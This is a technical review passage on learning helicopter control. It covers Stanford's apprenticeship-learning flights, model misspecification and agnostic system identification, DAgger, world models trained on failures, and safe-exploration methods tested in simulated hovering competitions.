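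They also tested the simulator carefully before risking the aircraft. They worried mainly that its errors at successive moments might be correlated and so add up instead of cancelling, which would make the real helicopter stray further than the model predicted. So they compared predictions with recorded flight over several lengths of time and checked whether the real state nearly always stayed within the predicted range.

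On its first flight, the policy held the helicopter in a stable hover. Ng and colleagues plotted about thirty seconds of this hover beside one by a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50, and the policy was steadier. With only one recording of each, the plots are weak evidence that the policy is steadier than pilots in general, but they show that it worked outside the simulator.

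The team then took the first three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a competition run by the Academy of Model Aeronautics. In one, the helicopter flies backwards around a triangle, turning on the spot along the way. In another, it circles a point while keeping its nose towards the centre. The third is a vertical rectangle with a turn on the spot halfway up or down each side. The controller followed each path by steering the helicopter to hover at a target that moved slowly along it.

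Following a moving target caused two problems. The helicopter always lagged a little behind the target, and the original reward would have made it fly more aggressively to close this harmless gap. The team instead penalised its distance from the nearest part of the path and rewarded progress along the path. The helicopter also responded faster vertically than horizontally, so a diagonal climb started too steeply and bowed outwards. The team corrected this by delaying the vertical part of the target's motion, and the learning algorithm chose the length of the delay. The researchers wrote that the retrained policy flew all three manoeuvres "fairly accurately", but they gave no error figures.

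The first inverted hover was in December 2003, according to Stanford University's list of flights. A helicopter can hover upside down only if its collective pitch is negative, so that the rotor pushes air towards what is normally the top of the aircraft. The inverted hover was a steady state, like the upright one, so the controller could correct small errors around a single attitude throughout the flight.

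### Flips, rolls and funnels

In the 2006 flights, Abbeel and colleagues had their helicopter repeat flips and rolls with no pause between them. During a flip, the helicopter passes through a vertical attitude in which the rotor's thrust points sideways and nothing holds the aircraft up. It falls, and the controller has to regain the height with negative collective while the helicopter is inverted, without stopping the rotation. Because there was no hover after each flip in which to correct errors, the controller had to correct them while the helicopter was still turning over.

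The team built the model for these manoeuvres from the five minutes of upright flying and never had to revise it. But the loop's iteration count includes only new models, not corrections such as the change of reward that stopped the first flip controller from oscillating, so it understates how many times people had to step in between the first flight and a good one.

Funnels needed two iterations of the loop, even though the pilot had demonstrated them. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its tail (or its nose) towards the centre, tilted so that part of the thrust supplies the force that keeps it turning. For a circle of radius $r$ at speed $v$, the required tilt is

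$$\theta = \arctan\frac{v^2}{rg}$$

At the reported speed of 5.3 metres per second and radius of 5 metres, the tail-in funnel requires the helicopter to tilt about 30 degrees. The helicopter completed twelve circuits, each lasting about six seconds. Its root-mean-square (RMS) position error was 1.5 metres and its heading error was 15 degrees. An RMS error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

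Abbeel and colleagues say that expert pilots can match the autonomous helicopter's accuracy, an error of 1.5 metres on a 5-metre circle, for one or two circuits at most. They offer no measurements of the pilots, so this is an informed opinion.

The funnel controllers also relied on a penalty on accumulated heading error. Without it, the nose drifted 20 to 40 degrees off its intended heading, which made the controller's linear approximation of the dynamics so inaccurate that the controller often failed entirely. The paper does not report whether any of these failures damaged a helicopter.

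### Two airshows

Once the team could learn paths from demonstrations, it began flying manoeuvres in sequence instead of one at a time. The first airshow, which Stanford University dates to November 2007, included about a dozen manoeuvres, among them loops, flips, rolls, a tic-toc and a "hurricane", which is a fast funnel flown backwards. A second airshow in June 2008 had a harder set of manoeuvres. The controller also had to manage the transitions, since each manoeuvre began in whatever state the helicopter was in when the last one ended.

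For the first airshow, Abbeel and colleagues measured an RMS position error of 3.29 metres on the computer's first attempt and 1.75 metres after the team had added data from the computer's own flights to the model. The helicopters were about 1.4 metres long, so the error fell from more than two lengths to a little over one. The cameras' error of about 25 centimetres is too small to explain the change.

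The controllers had followed the path almost perfectly in simulation, which was nearly inevitable because the local models came from the same demonstrations as the path. The 3.29 metres are therefore a rough indication of what the simulator missed, such as wind and the remaining errors in the model. Flights by the computer also help correct the model's errors, because the computer flies the same path so consistently that the new data fall where the model needs them.

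The evidence for the improvement is a single pair of numbers. Abbeel and colleagues do not report how many flights separated the two measurements or how windy it was each time, and a calmer day would also have reduced the error. The drop in error is consistent with the 2005 theorem, which implies that new flight data should correct the model, but nobody flew the airshow repeatedly without the new data to see how much the error varied without it.

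A second comparison was between the new system and the 2006 controller, which followed hand-made paths. During in-place rolls, the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to the roll axis had a standard deviation of about 4.6 metres with the old controller and about 2.3 metres with the new one. The helicopter also used less collective with the new system, which suggests that it used less energy. Flips improved in the same ways. However, the new system had both a learned path and local models, while the old one had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The new system's success at the tic-toc, where hand-made paths had failed, doesn't show this either.

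It is harder to settle whether the computer flew better than the pilot who taught it. For rolls, flips, tic-tocs and both airshows, Abbeel and colleagues plotted three of the pilot's demonstrations beside one "representative" flight by the computer, and the computer usually stayed closer to the intended path. But the researchers chose that flight and had computed the path themselves, partly from advice that the pilot's demonstrations did not fully follow. Oremus (2008), in *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, reports that the pilot, Garett Oku, also thought the helicopter had become smoother and more consistent than he was. His opinion is probably the best evidence, because an expert pilot has little reason to overpraise a computer's flying.

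### Keeping track of the helicopter

All of these flights depended on knowing where the helicopter was, which turned out to be one of the hardest parts of the project. Ng described the team's attempts years later in *Andrew Ng*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. For inverted flight, the team added a second satellite receiver facing down, but it could not lock on quickly enough during a flip. They also spent about a year on specialised receiver hardware that did not work. The ground cameras solved the problem, and only then could the team concentrate on the learning.

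Oremus describes a day in 2008 when shifting clouds made the camera tracking system lose the helicopter. The computer beeped, the researchers took back control, and the helicopter landed safely. A better dynamics model would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the tracking. Even with a good controller and a well-practised routine, the system sometimes needed a safety pilot who could see the aircraft.

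### Landing without engine power

The most convincing flight test was of autorotation, in which the pilot has one chance to use the energy stored in the rotor for a soft landing. Earlier researchers had analysed autorotation and designed controllers for it, but nobody had landed a real helicopter with one.

Abbeel and colleagues recorded ten minutes of autorotations by their pilot, along with control sweeps under power. They then divided the manoeuvre into three phases:

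1. In the glide, the helicopter flies forward at 8 metres per second and sinks at 5, with a target rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute.
2. At 9 metres above the ground, it begins the flare, pitching back to lose its speed. Without a flare it would hit the ground in less than two seconds.
3. At half a metre, it tries to hover level. The rotor gradually slows, and the helicopter settles onto the ground.

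The rotor turned at about 1,700 revolutions per minute under power. It turned more slowly in the glide, and because its stored energy grows with the square of its speed, it held less than half as much energy.

For the flare, the team slowed down the pilot's best demonstration instead of copying it exactly, because they recognized that a slower approach would be safer for the computer. The pilot could judge height well from the ground but had only a rough idea of the rotor speed, and so preferred to arrive fast and convert the extra speed into rotor energy at the right moment. The computer didn't need the extra speed because it had a sensor on the rotor shaft and could hold the rotor speed accurately throughout the descent.

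The helicopter made 25 of these landings without damage. This is the only experiment for which Abbeel and colleagues report both attempts and successes, so it is the only one that gives an estimate of reliability. The estimate is imprecise, because a controller that damaged the helicopter in one landing out of nine would still complete 25 landings without damage about 5 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that failures were rarer than one in a hundred, the team would have needed about 300 landings in a row without damage.

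The engine was also still running. For safety or convenience, the team reduced it to idle, which disengaged a clutch and let the rotor spin freely. The aerodynamics were therefore the same as in a real failure. But the computer had advance notice of the loss of power, and it began each test from a steady hover followed by two seconds of forward flight. A real failure could happen in the middle of a turn or too close to the ground for a glide.

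### Chaos from demonstrations of flips

The computer had no demonstration of one manoeuvre, "chaos", in which the helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning about its vertical axis, usually at more than 300 degrees per second. Many pilots consider it the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre to learn. The team's standard method did not work for it because the dynamics were too nonlinear and unpredictable at that rate of spin.

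Staying in the air depends on the direction the rotor disc faces, not on where the nose points. Abbeel and colleagues therefore removed all rotation about the vertical axis from the dynamics model and from the path they had learned from demonstrations of flips. The controller planned how to turn the disc relative to the ground, and a separate step converted the plan into cyclic inputs for the nose's current direction. This produced an ordinary flip when the spin was set to zero and the maneuver called chaos when it was set to 320 degrees per second.

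The controller held each command fixed for a twentieth of a second, during which the helicopter turned 16 degrees, so a command aimed correctly at the start would point well off by the end. To correct for this, the controller rotated each command by 8 degrees, half the angle, so that its direction was right on average.

People, not the learner, worked out the geometry of chaos and decided that the spin could be separated from the rest. But the flights show that a demonstration can help with manoeuvres other than the one it records, if someone knows which parts of the problem will stay the same. The helicopter entered a kind of motion absent from the flip demonstrations while following a policy designed to fly well.

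### No exploring learner for comparison

In their 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues write that the exploration policies of E3 and its relatives "would invariably lead to crashes" on a helicopter. They flew no such policy, so the word "invariably" rests on the theoretical argument. That argument is strong for E3 as written but much weaker for more careful exploration. Someone could have added small disturbances to a working hover controller, high above the ground and with the safety pilot ready, and compared the resulting model with one built from the pilot's sweeps, but nobody on the project reports trying this.

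The flights show that a demonstration followed by a few attempts at flying well is enough to reach an expert's level at aerobatics, but not that this is the best use of flying time or that a little deliberate exploration by the computer would have been worse. The comparison is even less clear because the pilot's sweeps gave the system exploratory data from the start.

A count of crashes would help, because the case for avoiding exploration policies rests on the damage they could do. The 2003, 2006 and 2010 flight papers, the project's page and the 2008 newspaper report don't give one. Abbeel and Ng describe one crash, the rotor-head failure, but that is not enough to work out a crash rate per hour for each kind of flying. Papers and videos also tend to record what worked, so an engineer estimating the cost of repeating the project would have to guess.

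Abbeel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of reliability. Their controllers inherit some known tolerances from the linear quadratic regulator, for instance to inputs that act somewhat more strongly or later than expected. But that theory has no specific results for a helicopter whose mass, engine or servos have changed, or for the replanning in flight. They call the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, based on many successful flights and simulations, and point out that nobody has a better guarantee for the pilot. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a pilot has usually also shown an ability to handle situations outside the routine, such as the clouds of 2008.

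The two aerobatic helicopters were also small, weighing 5.1 and 4.85 kilograms, plus 0.44 for the instruments, and flew with no one aboard. They could perform only within view of the ground cameras, and position estimates got worse beyond about 40 metres. A team can risk letting a new controller make its first attempt at a tic-toc in the air on a small, uncrewed machine. The larger R-50 had hovered and flown its competition manoeuvres at much gentler attitudes, and none of these experiments tried aerobatics on an aircraft of that size.

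## When the learned model cannot match the machine

The 2005 theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real machine exactly. Five years later, Abbeel and colleagues called this "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter. Besides the airflow, their model left out the servos (the small motors that move the control rods) and an onboard control loop that converted the computer's turning-rate command into a tail rotor setting. Adding flight data still improved the flying, but no proof explained why.

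The proof that extra data can do no lasting harm relies on realizability, the assumption that at least one candidate model matches the machine. If every candidate is wrong somewhere, fitting data from one kind of flight can select a model that is badly wrong about another kind.

### One coefficient for two descents

A model that cannot match the machine can trap a learner. Suppose a helicopter has to land quickly and softly. In a gentle descent, one unit of collective produces three units of braking. In a steep descent, the rotor sinks into air it has already disturbed, and the same input produces only one unit. The model has a single braking coefficient $b$, which cannot be right for both descents. If all inputs are equally large, regression sets $b$ to the average braking per unit of collective over the records.

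The gentle descent takes 10 seconds and the steep one 4. A descent loses one point per second, plus 20 for a hard landing. To land softly, the gentle descent needs a $b$ of at least 1.5 and the steep one at least 3. In reality, then, the gentle descent lands softly and loses 10 points, while the steep one lands hard and loses 24.

The pilot demonstrates the gentle descent and supplies 100 records, so $b = 3$. The model predicts that a steep descent would also end softly, at a cost of only 4. The learner tries it and lands hard. The test adds 400 records, and the new estimate is

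$$b = \frac{100\times 3 + 400\times 1}{500} = 1.4$$

The model now predicts a hard landing for both descents, with a cost of 30 for the gentle one and 24 for the steep one. The learner chooses the steep descent again, and every further test moves $b$ closer to 1.

The first mistake arose because the planner exploited the model's error about steep descents. The second is harder to escape, and arose because the new data made the model less accurate where the pilot flies. In the 2005 proof, a failed test is useful because it exposes a wrong prediction, but here the model correctly predicts the landing's cost of 24. The only error that still matters is in its prediction for the gentle descent, which the learner no longer flies.

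Better models reduce the first problem but rarely remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation of a world model (a learned dynamics model, often a large neural network) as a case where the model ranks one policy above another that performs better in reality. The paper proves that in a finite MDP, such pairs exist whenever the policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or all the policies tie, either in the model or in reality. The result still holds when the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

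Many of these disagreements are too small to matter. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a model within variational distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, reality and the model cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than $\Delta$ as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\Delta)+\sqrt{(1-\Delta)^2+4\Delta/\varepsilon}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 1$, the limit is about 33 steps, or two-thirds of a second at 50 decisions per second. This is a worst case, but it suggests why long plans in a slightly wrong model are risky.

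### Half of each round from the expert

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a guarantee that does not require realizability, the assumption that the class of models contains the true machine. System identification means building a model of a machine from observations, and "agnostic" means doing so without that assumption.

They first analysed the simplest approach, which they call batch: collect data once, fit a model, and compute a policy. The data come from an exploration distribution $\nu$ over states and actions. Despite the name, $\nu$ need not come from an exploration policy, and an expert's flights will do. How well $\nu$ covers a policy $\pi$ depends on the coefficient

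$$c_\nu^{\pi} = \sup_{s,a}\frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

where $D_\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ visits a state-action pair. The coefficient is 1 if the data come from $\pi$ itself, and infinite if $\pi$ goes somewhere the data never do, as in the first steep descent. The batch guarantee includes this coefficient for the learned policy, which nobody knows in advance. The best protection is often to spread the data evenly over all states and actions, but on a helicopter that would include the fatal ones.

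Their own method repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current model.
2. Collect a set number of records, tossing a fair coin for each. On heads, draw the record from $\nu$. On tails, run the current policy from the start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keep the last transition.
3. Pass the records to a no-regret learner, which chooses the next model.

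After $N$ rounds, the method returns the policy that performed best, or picks one of the $N$ policies at random for each flight.

A no-regret learner chooses a model each round before it receives that round's data. Its regret is its total error minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and its average regret per round must shrink to zero. For many types of model, refitting to all the data so far, with a small penalty on large parameters, is enough to achieve this.

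The 2005 loop also refits to all its data, so the main change is the coin flip. In the landing example, if half of the 400 new records are the pilot's and half are the learner's, $b$ becomes $(300\times3+200\times1)/500 = 2.2$. This value is wrong for both descents, but with it the model correctly predicts that the gentle descent lands softly and the steep one lands hard, so the learner picks the gentle one. All later records then come from gentle descents, and $b$ climbs towards 3 without reaching it.

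### The guarantee and its terms

Ross and Bagnell measure a policy by $J$, its expected total discounted cost, so lower is better. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, such as the expert's, they prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\bar\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\varepsilon_{\text{oc}} + c_\nu^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}}+\bar\varepsilon_{\text{rgt}}\right]$$

- $\hat\pi$ is the best of the $N$ policies and $\bar\pi$ the random choice among them.
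- $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the average amount by which $\pi'$ beats the computed policies inside the models. It is at most zero if the planning is perfect.
- $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ measures how well the exploration data cover the comparison policy. The coefficient for the learned policy has gone, because half the data come from the learned policies themselves.
- $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step. The fraction converts errors in single predictions into errors in total cost.
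- $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is the average error of the best model in the class on the combined data. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities, which is twice the variational distance.
- $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{rgt}}$ is the average regret, which vanishes as the rounds continue.

The term $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is zero if some model in the class matches the machine exactly (realizability). Otherwise, it remains however much data the learner collects. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the exploration data come from the expert. Even with perfect planning and no regret, a model error of 0.001 then allows a shortfall of 9.9, where the highest possible total cost is 100. If no model in the class fits the combined data well, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Ross and Bagnell conclude that if the method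 doesn't find a good policy, the engineer needs a better class of models.

This result is mainly about performance, but it also weakly limits crashes during training if crashes have a high cost, because $J(\bar\pi)$ is the average cost of the policies that the learner flew. Suppose a crashed helicopter incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever and the expert's cost is close to zero. A crash at take-off then has a cost of 100, so a shortfall of 9.9 allows about one training flight in ten to end this way. The crash rate can be higher in early rounds because the regret is still large. Like the 2005 theorem, this result assumes that every flight starts with an intact helicopter.

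### Simulated hovers and funnels

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter from Abbeel and Ng's work, with 21 state variables and four controls. The expert was a controller computed from a linear approximation of the simulator's true dynamics. Exploration data came from the expert, the expert with noise added to its controls, or small random departures from the target path.

In the hovering task, each method collected 100 records a round. It ran for 50 rounds without a control delay and 100 rounds with a delay of one time step. The delay deliberately violated realizability, because the model used only the current state and could not represent an input that had not yet taken effect. The second task was a nose-in funnel of four turns at a radius of 5, with 500 records a round for 100 rounds. The researchers repeated all the experiments twenty times.

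The new method outperformed batch learning in all three settings with every source of exploration data. In each hovering test, batch learning did well with only one of the three sources. The new method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose linear approximation was less accurate in the states that noise and delay pushed the helicopter into. A method without a dynamics model, given 500 records a round, only reduced the average cost of a hover to about 15,000 in 100 rounds.

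The 2005 loop improved at first and then levelled off in both tasks. Ross and Bagnell blame the lack of expert data after the first round, and the landing example shows how that can happen. But their version of the loop started with very little expert data, only 100 records out of 5,000 in the shorter hovering test. The Stanford pilot supplied far more, and the real loop ended within three rounds, so data from the computer's flights had little time to outweigh the pilot's. The later local models also helped, because data from one part of a manoeuvre could hardly degrade the model of another.

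These experiments measured how many test flights training needed, but not how dangerous the training would be. During training for the hover, the researchers stopped any run that strayed too far from the target, because a safety pilot would have had to rescue a real helicopter at that point. In the simulator, they only had to restart. The published comparison does not count these stops.

### Copying the pilot

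The method adapts an earlier one for copying an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one wrong action can lead a program that copies an expert to a state the expert never visited. The program has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

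If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, its total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. For a hover of 1,750 steps and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 306 points out of a possible 1,750.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program runs its current policy, the expert gives the correct action for every state the policy reached, and the program retrains on all the examples so far. If the retrained policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states it visits, it loses at most $uT\epsilon$ more points than the expert, where $u$ is the most points one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 10$, the hover loses at most 1.75 points.

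On a helicopter, $u$ is small only if the expert can recover from the mistake. If an action breaks the rotor head, $u$ is as large as the remaining flight time, and the better bound offers no improvement.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Ordinary copying did not improve with more demonstration laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the copying program often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no example showed a jump from right beside one.

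DAgger lets a poor policy make mistakes during training. This was safe in the kart-racing game, which put the kart back on the track after every fall, but a helicopter could crash. DAgger also requires more from an expert than model learning does. To correct a computer flying the helicopter, a pilot would have to give the right stick positions without being in control. A dynamics model doesn't need these labels because the flight recording already contains the next state.

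For machines with continuous controls, copying can be worse than the $T^2$ bound suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable. Expert data with good coverage prevents this, even on an unstable machine. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid this growth, and studies other changes, such as collecting expert data with more exploration. The Stanford pilot's stick sweeps served a similar purpose for the dynamics model.

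Copying the expert also has a realizability problem. Most of the theory assumes that the learner can represent a policy that matches the expert's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this assumption impractical and drops it.

### Errors that matter to the plan

Ross and Bagnell's method still selects models by their average prediction error, which can favour the wrong model. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which only the first decision has a large effect on the cost. One model is right about that decision and wrong about everything afterwards, while the other is wrong only about the first decision. The second model has the lower prediction error, and Ross and Bagnell's method eventually chose it in the paper's experiment.

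Vemula and colleagues instead compare outcomes by their value. Let $V(s)$ be the future cost from state $s$ under the current policy and model. For an observed next state $s'$, a candidate model $M$ has the error

$$\left|\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s''\sim M}[V(s'')]\,\right|$$

In this version, a wrong prediction counts only if it changes the expected cost, and the learner chose the useful model more often. But the value function $V$ is hard to compute accurately for a large system, so its experiments covered only a small finite problem and a linear one.

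A second change, which works on larger problems, is to have the planner improve the policy only at states drawn from the exploration distribution, instead of searching for the best policy anywhere in the model. This takes less computation and gives the planner fewer chances to exploit model errors in states the expert never visited. On the 2012 helicopter task, Vemula and colleagues ran a single LQR calculation along the desired path each round, whereas the older method repeated the calculation until it converged. Over ten runs, their method found a better policy from the same amount of data. But the coverage coefficient now multiplies the planning error too, so poor exploration data do more harm. All of these gains are in performance and computing time, and all the experiments were simulated.

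### World models that expect success

Recent work in robot learning has returned to training on mixed data, with far larger models. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) cites Ross and Bagnell's argument for training a world model on both demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The robot starts with a policy copied from demonstrations and searches inside the model for small corrections. On twelve simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a door, this method beat copying from the same demonstrations. On the tasks where the copying program was given more data, its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and did not catch up even with 200, roughly ten times as many as the new method had. Training the world model on the mixed data improved early results on one task and final results on another.

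Many robot world models have the opposite problem from the landing example, with plenty of expert data but few failures. *VLAW* (2026) describes the resulting models as over-optimistic and corrects them with recordings of the robot's real attempts, including failures. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduces VLAW's procedure and reports signs that a model still tends to predict the expert's success when given an action no expert would take.

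Failed attempts are useless to a program that learns by copying, but a world model can still learn from them how the world responds. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested this on a block-pushing task with 8,000 extra failed attempts. The success rate of a policy trained by copying fell from 15.1 to 13.6 per cent. The average success rate of policies trained inside the world model rose from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent, a small gain given that results varied by about two points.

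The robot's own failures may not be the best ones to learn from. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts and ran them, in simulation or on hardware, to see which failed. On a real robot arm, a model trained only on successes predicted success for 90 per cent of the attempts that failed. Adding the altered demonstrations reduced this to 33 per cent. They also helped the model separate success from failure much better than an equal number of fresh failures from the robot's policy did, with a gap in predicted value of 0.124 against 0.014. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration isolates the change that caused the failure. The comparison concerns the model's predictions, so it does not contradict Ross and Bagnell's result about the policies produced by the whole loop.

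Where the failures happen matters most for safety during learning. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) produced them entirely in simulation by shifting, turning or mistiming successful grasps of 96 objects, for a total of 62,000 recordings. Further training on the failures alone reduced two world models' errors in predicting an object's motion by about a quarter, and the models also improved on videos of real failures. Successful grasps were still the best data for predicting how a robot keeps hold of an object.

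## Exploring close to a safe baseline

The 2005 loop stops once the learner performs about as well as its teacher. To do much better, or to learn behaviour the teacher never showed, a learner usually has to try actions missing from the recordings. It can limit the danger by starting from a baseline policy that already works safely and changing it in small steps.

García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm based on this idea, called Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). It doesn't use a dynamics model, but it needs a baseline that can act during learning as well as demonstrate the task beforehand, so a recording alone is not enough.

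### Copying the baseline case by case

PI-SRL stores its policy as a list of cases. Each case holds a state, the action to take there, and an estimate of the future reward from that state. In a new state $s$, the learner finds the stored state $s_i$ with the smallest distance

$$d(s,s_i)=\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-s_{i,j})^2}$$

and takes the action stored with it.

García and Fernández tried filling the list by running the baseline on a simulated helicopter hover and storing everything it did. After 100 episodes they had 600,000 cases, but the program that used them to copy the baseline still crashed continually. Small errors added up until the helicopter was far from every stored state, as also happens with other programs that copy an expert.

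They had more success when they let the copy fly while it was still learning:

1. If the nearest case lies within a threshold distance $\theta$, the state counts as known, and the learner takes the stored action.
2. If not, the state counts as unknown. The baseline chooses the action, and the learner stores the state and action as a new case.
3. When the list grows beyond a set maximum, the learner deletes the cases it has used least.

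The new cases therefore come from states that the copy's own flying leads to, as in DAgger, but here the baseline takes over as soon as the copy leaves familiar states. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states when the baseline flies, which was 0.3 for the helicopter. With at most 49,735 cases, about a twelfth of the number that had failed, the copy hovered without crashing. It earned an average of −85,130 per episode, slightly worse than the baseline's −78,036. (The rewards are penalties for being away from the target, so numbers closer to zero are better.)

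### Adding noise and keeping what helps

The learner then tries to improve on the copy. It first flies the copy for a number of episodes and averages the rewards that followed each stored state, which gives the estimates $V$. Each later episode works as follows:

1. In a known state, the learner takes the stored action plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
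2. In an unknown state, the baseline flies until the helicopter is back in a known one.
3. At the end, the learner ignores the episode unless its total reward came within 5 per cent of the best so far.
4. If the episode was good enough, the learner computes $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ for each known state, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. If $\delta$ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one and the estimate $V(s)$ goes up. The unknown states become new cases, with the baseline's actions.

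Suppose a stored state has a value of −10 and there is no discount. A slightly altered action earns a reward of −0.5 and leads to a state with a value of −9. Then $\delta$ is 0.5, and the learner keeps the new action. If the next state had a value of −9.8, $\delta$ would be −0.3, and the learner would keep the old action.

This rule can replace a good action with a worse one because of luck. A gust may push the helicopter towards its target just as the learner tries the worse action, and one positive $\delta$ is enough to cause the replacement. García and Fernández say the update can be understood as risk-seeking, which is odd for a safety method. Ignoring poor episodes limits the harm, because an episode that ends in a crash rarely scores well enough to change the policy.

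They call $\sigma$ the risk parameter. They advise starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. This advice is sensible in a simulator, but following it on a real helicopter could mean crashing the aircraft to find the limit.

At a fixed $\sigma$, though, PI-SRL can identify danger without crashing first, because it treats every unfamiliar state as risky. García and Fernández compared it with a method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which estimates the probability $\rho(s)$ of ending in a crash and ranks states by $\xi V(s) - \rho(s)$, where $\xi$ sets the weight of reward relative to risk. That method can estimate $\rho$ only after repeated crashes, and this took about 3,000 episodes in the hovering task. It crashed more often than PI-SRL and hovered worse at every weight they tried.

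### Hovering at five levels of risk

The simulated helicopter's controller made ten decisions a second for ten minutes, or 6,000 per episode, unless the helicopter crashed first. The helicopter counted as crashed if it strayed more than 20 metres from the target, moved faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilted more than 30 degrees, or spun faster than two turns a second. García and Fernández tested five values of $\sigma$ in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. They also ran an evolutionary learner that had won a hovering competition.

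The table gives average rewards per episode. The figures for the three learners cover the whole of training, including the poor early episodes.

| Policy or learner | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −78,036 | None |
| Copy of the baseline | −85,130 | None |
| PI-SRL, medium risk ($\sigma = 0.0009$) | −36,020 | None |
| PI-SRL, high risk ($\sigma = 0.009$) | −15,140 | A low number |
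| Evolutionary learner | −14,260 | Significantly more than PI-SRL |

PI-SRL also avoided crashes at the two lowest settings, $\sigma = 0$ (low risk) and $\sigma = 0.00009$ (medium risk). The medium setting cut the baseline's average penalty by more than half, with no crash in 50,000 episodes, or about 8,300 hours of simulated flight. García and Fernández describe the hovering at both settings as weak, which it was compared with hovering at high risk. Raising $\sigma$ tenfold, to the high-risk setting, cut the penalty to about a fifth of the baseline's but caused the first crashes. Another tenfold increase caused more crashes without improving the reward.

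The evolutionary learner's penalty was about 6 per cent smaller than PI-SRL's at high risk. All its crashes came early in training, whereas PI-SRL's came later, so an operator could not make PI-SRL safe just by supervising the first few hundred flights.

The amount of flying is a more serious obstacle. A single run of 5,000 ten-minute episodes takes 833 hours, or almost 35 days of nonstop flight. The Stanford team needed only about twenty minutes of a pilot's flying for its dynamics model, whereas PI-SRL must test every change in flight. Its safety record at medium risk is impressive, but a small helicopter is unlikely to fly long enough to benefit from the method.

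The results also depend on the baseline. García and Fernández repeated the high-risk experiment with a starting policy that crashed occasionally. The learner still became nearly optimal, but it crashed more while learning. When they started from a policy that crashed in almost every episode, the learner improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

### Evolution in the hovering competition

Martín H. and de Lope developed the evolutionary learner for the hovering event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition. The event used a Stanford simulator of the XCell Tempest. *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2009) describes their method. An evolutionary method keeps a population of policies, here neural networks, and scores each one in flight. It then makes new policies by combining the better ones or changing their weights at random.

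The wind differed between tests, and the entrants were not told how. Every episode counted towards the score, including those a learner spent looking for a good policy. After a crash, the learner received the worst possible reward for the rest of the episode. The organisers supplied a baseline policy that never crashed but could not keep the helicopter consistently close to the target.

Two teams evolved policies from this baseline. The winning team did so before the tests, evolving one policy for each of ten practice winds. In each test, it flew every policy for one episode and used the best for the remaining 990. It never crashed in fifteen tests. The entry by Martín H. and de Lope evolved its policies during the tests and allowed only very small changes to the baseline. It kept up with the winner for about a third of the competition, then finished fourth because of three crashes. It averaged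 only one crash per 5,000 episodes, but its total penalty was at least a hundred times the winner's.

Starting from the baseline made evolution faster because the first policies could already stay in the air, but it did not always improve the result. The winning team also evolved the simplest kind of network from scratch, in simulation, and reached nearly the same final score.

In 2009 the organisers made the wind change during each flight. After nineteen of the twenty tests, an updated entry from the Madrid team had 85 per cent more penalty than its closest rival. The rival then crashed once in the last test, while trying a policy it had evolved inside a learned dynamics model, and the Madrid team won. The win was partly luck, because the rival's method crashed in about 1 per cent of tests in later reruns, which gives it an 18 per cent chance of at least one crash in twenty. Still, the scoring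 resembled the economics of a real helicopter, where one crash can cost more than thousands of slightly better flights can gain.

### Letting the baseline fly first

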